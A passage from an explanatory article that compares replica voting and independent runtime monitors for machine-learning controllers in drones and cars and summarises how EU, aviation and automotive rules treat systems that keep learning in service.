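| All replicas perform poorly within safe limits | Misses it | Misses it |
| One software bug affects all replicas | Misses it if they all behave alike | Acts on dangerous results, if the monitor's software is separate |
| A shared sensor drifts slowly | Misses it | Acts only with a second source of information |

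Voting keeps hardware faults from affecting the machine and lets learning continue, while a monitor limits the damage from errors that the healthy learners share. In a drone with three replicas, the monitor should check the command after the vote, so that it also covers mistakes in the voting.

If money or weight allows for only one of them, a monitor with its own sensor is probably the better choice for a learner. It also covers hardware faults, though less smoothly, because it has to interrupt the learner. This advice depends on having a safe controller that can recover the machine, and one may not exist for a drone flying at its limits through a narrow gap.

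### What the rules accept

The law and the technical standards treat online learning differently. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to resist errors and faults as far as possible, and lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to do this. Developers of systems that continue to learn in service must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, a feedback loop like that of the car that stopped braking hard after a skid. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning. The Act permits online learning, and under Article 43, the provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes that it planned and documented in the original one.

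These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars and drones are largely outside Article 15 because the Act leaves them to their own sector's legislation, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

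Aviation guidance is much more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the second issue of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), covers models that finish training before approval and stay frozen afterwards, and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), separates "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" ones, and proposes gaining experience with learned systems first. The draft of a joint industry standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, also covers models trained before approval. These documents contain no accepted method for certifying an online learner for an airliner, regardless of how many replicas the design has.

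ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. It allows a manufacturer to split a demanding safety requirement between two redundant parts and develop each less rigorously, but only if an analysis of dependent failures shows that the parts are sufficiently independent. Dependent failures include those with a common cause and those in which one part's fault makes another fail. Under the standard, identical copies are generally not enough. The same objection would apply to three replicas of a learner, and to diverse learners whose errors coincide as often as those of the Wuppertal networks.

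A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI system is safe, and for continued checks once the vehicle is on the road. This argument is hard to maintain for an online learner, because the learner's test results soon go out of date.

Simplex partly avoids the problem, because the manufacturer can base the safety case on the fixed monitor and the safe controller, and treat the learner as a component that may fail at any time. The authority would then have to accept the safe region, the switching and the independence of the monitor's sensors, none of which change when the learner does. The F-15 team justified its flights in much the same way, but for a research aircraft with a test pilot on board and engineers watching from a control room.
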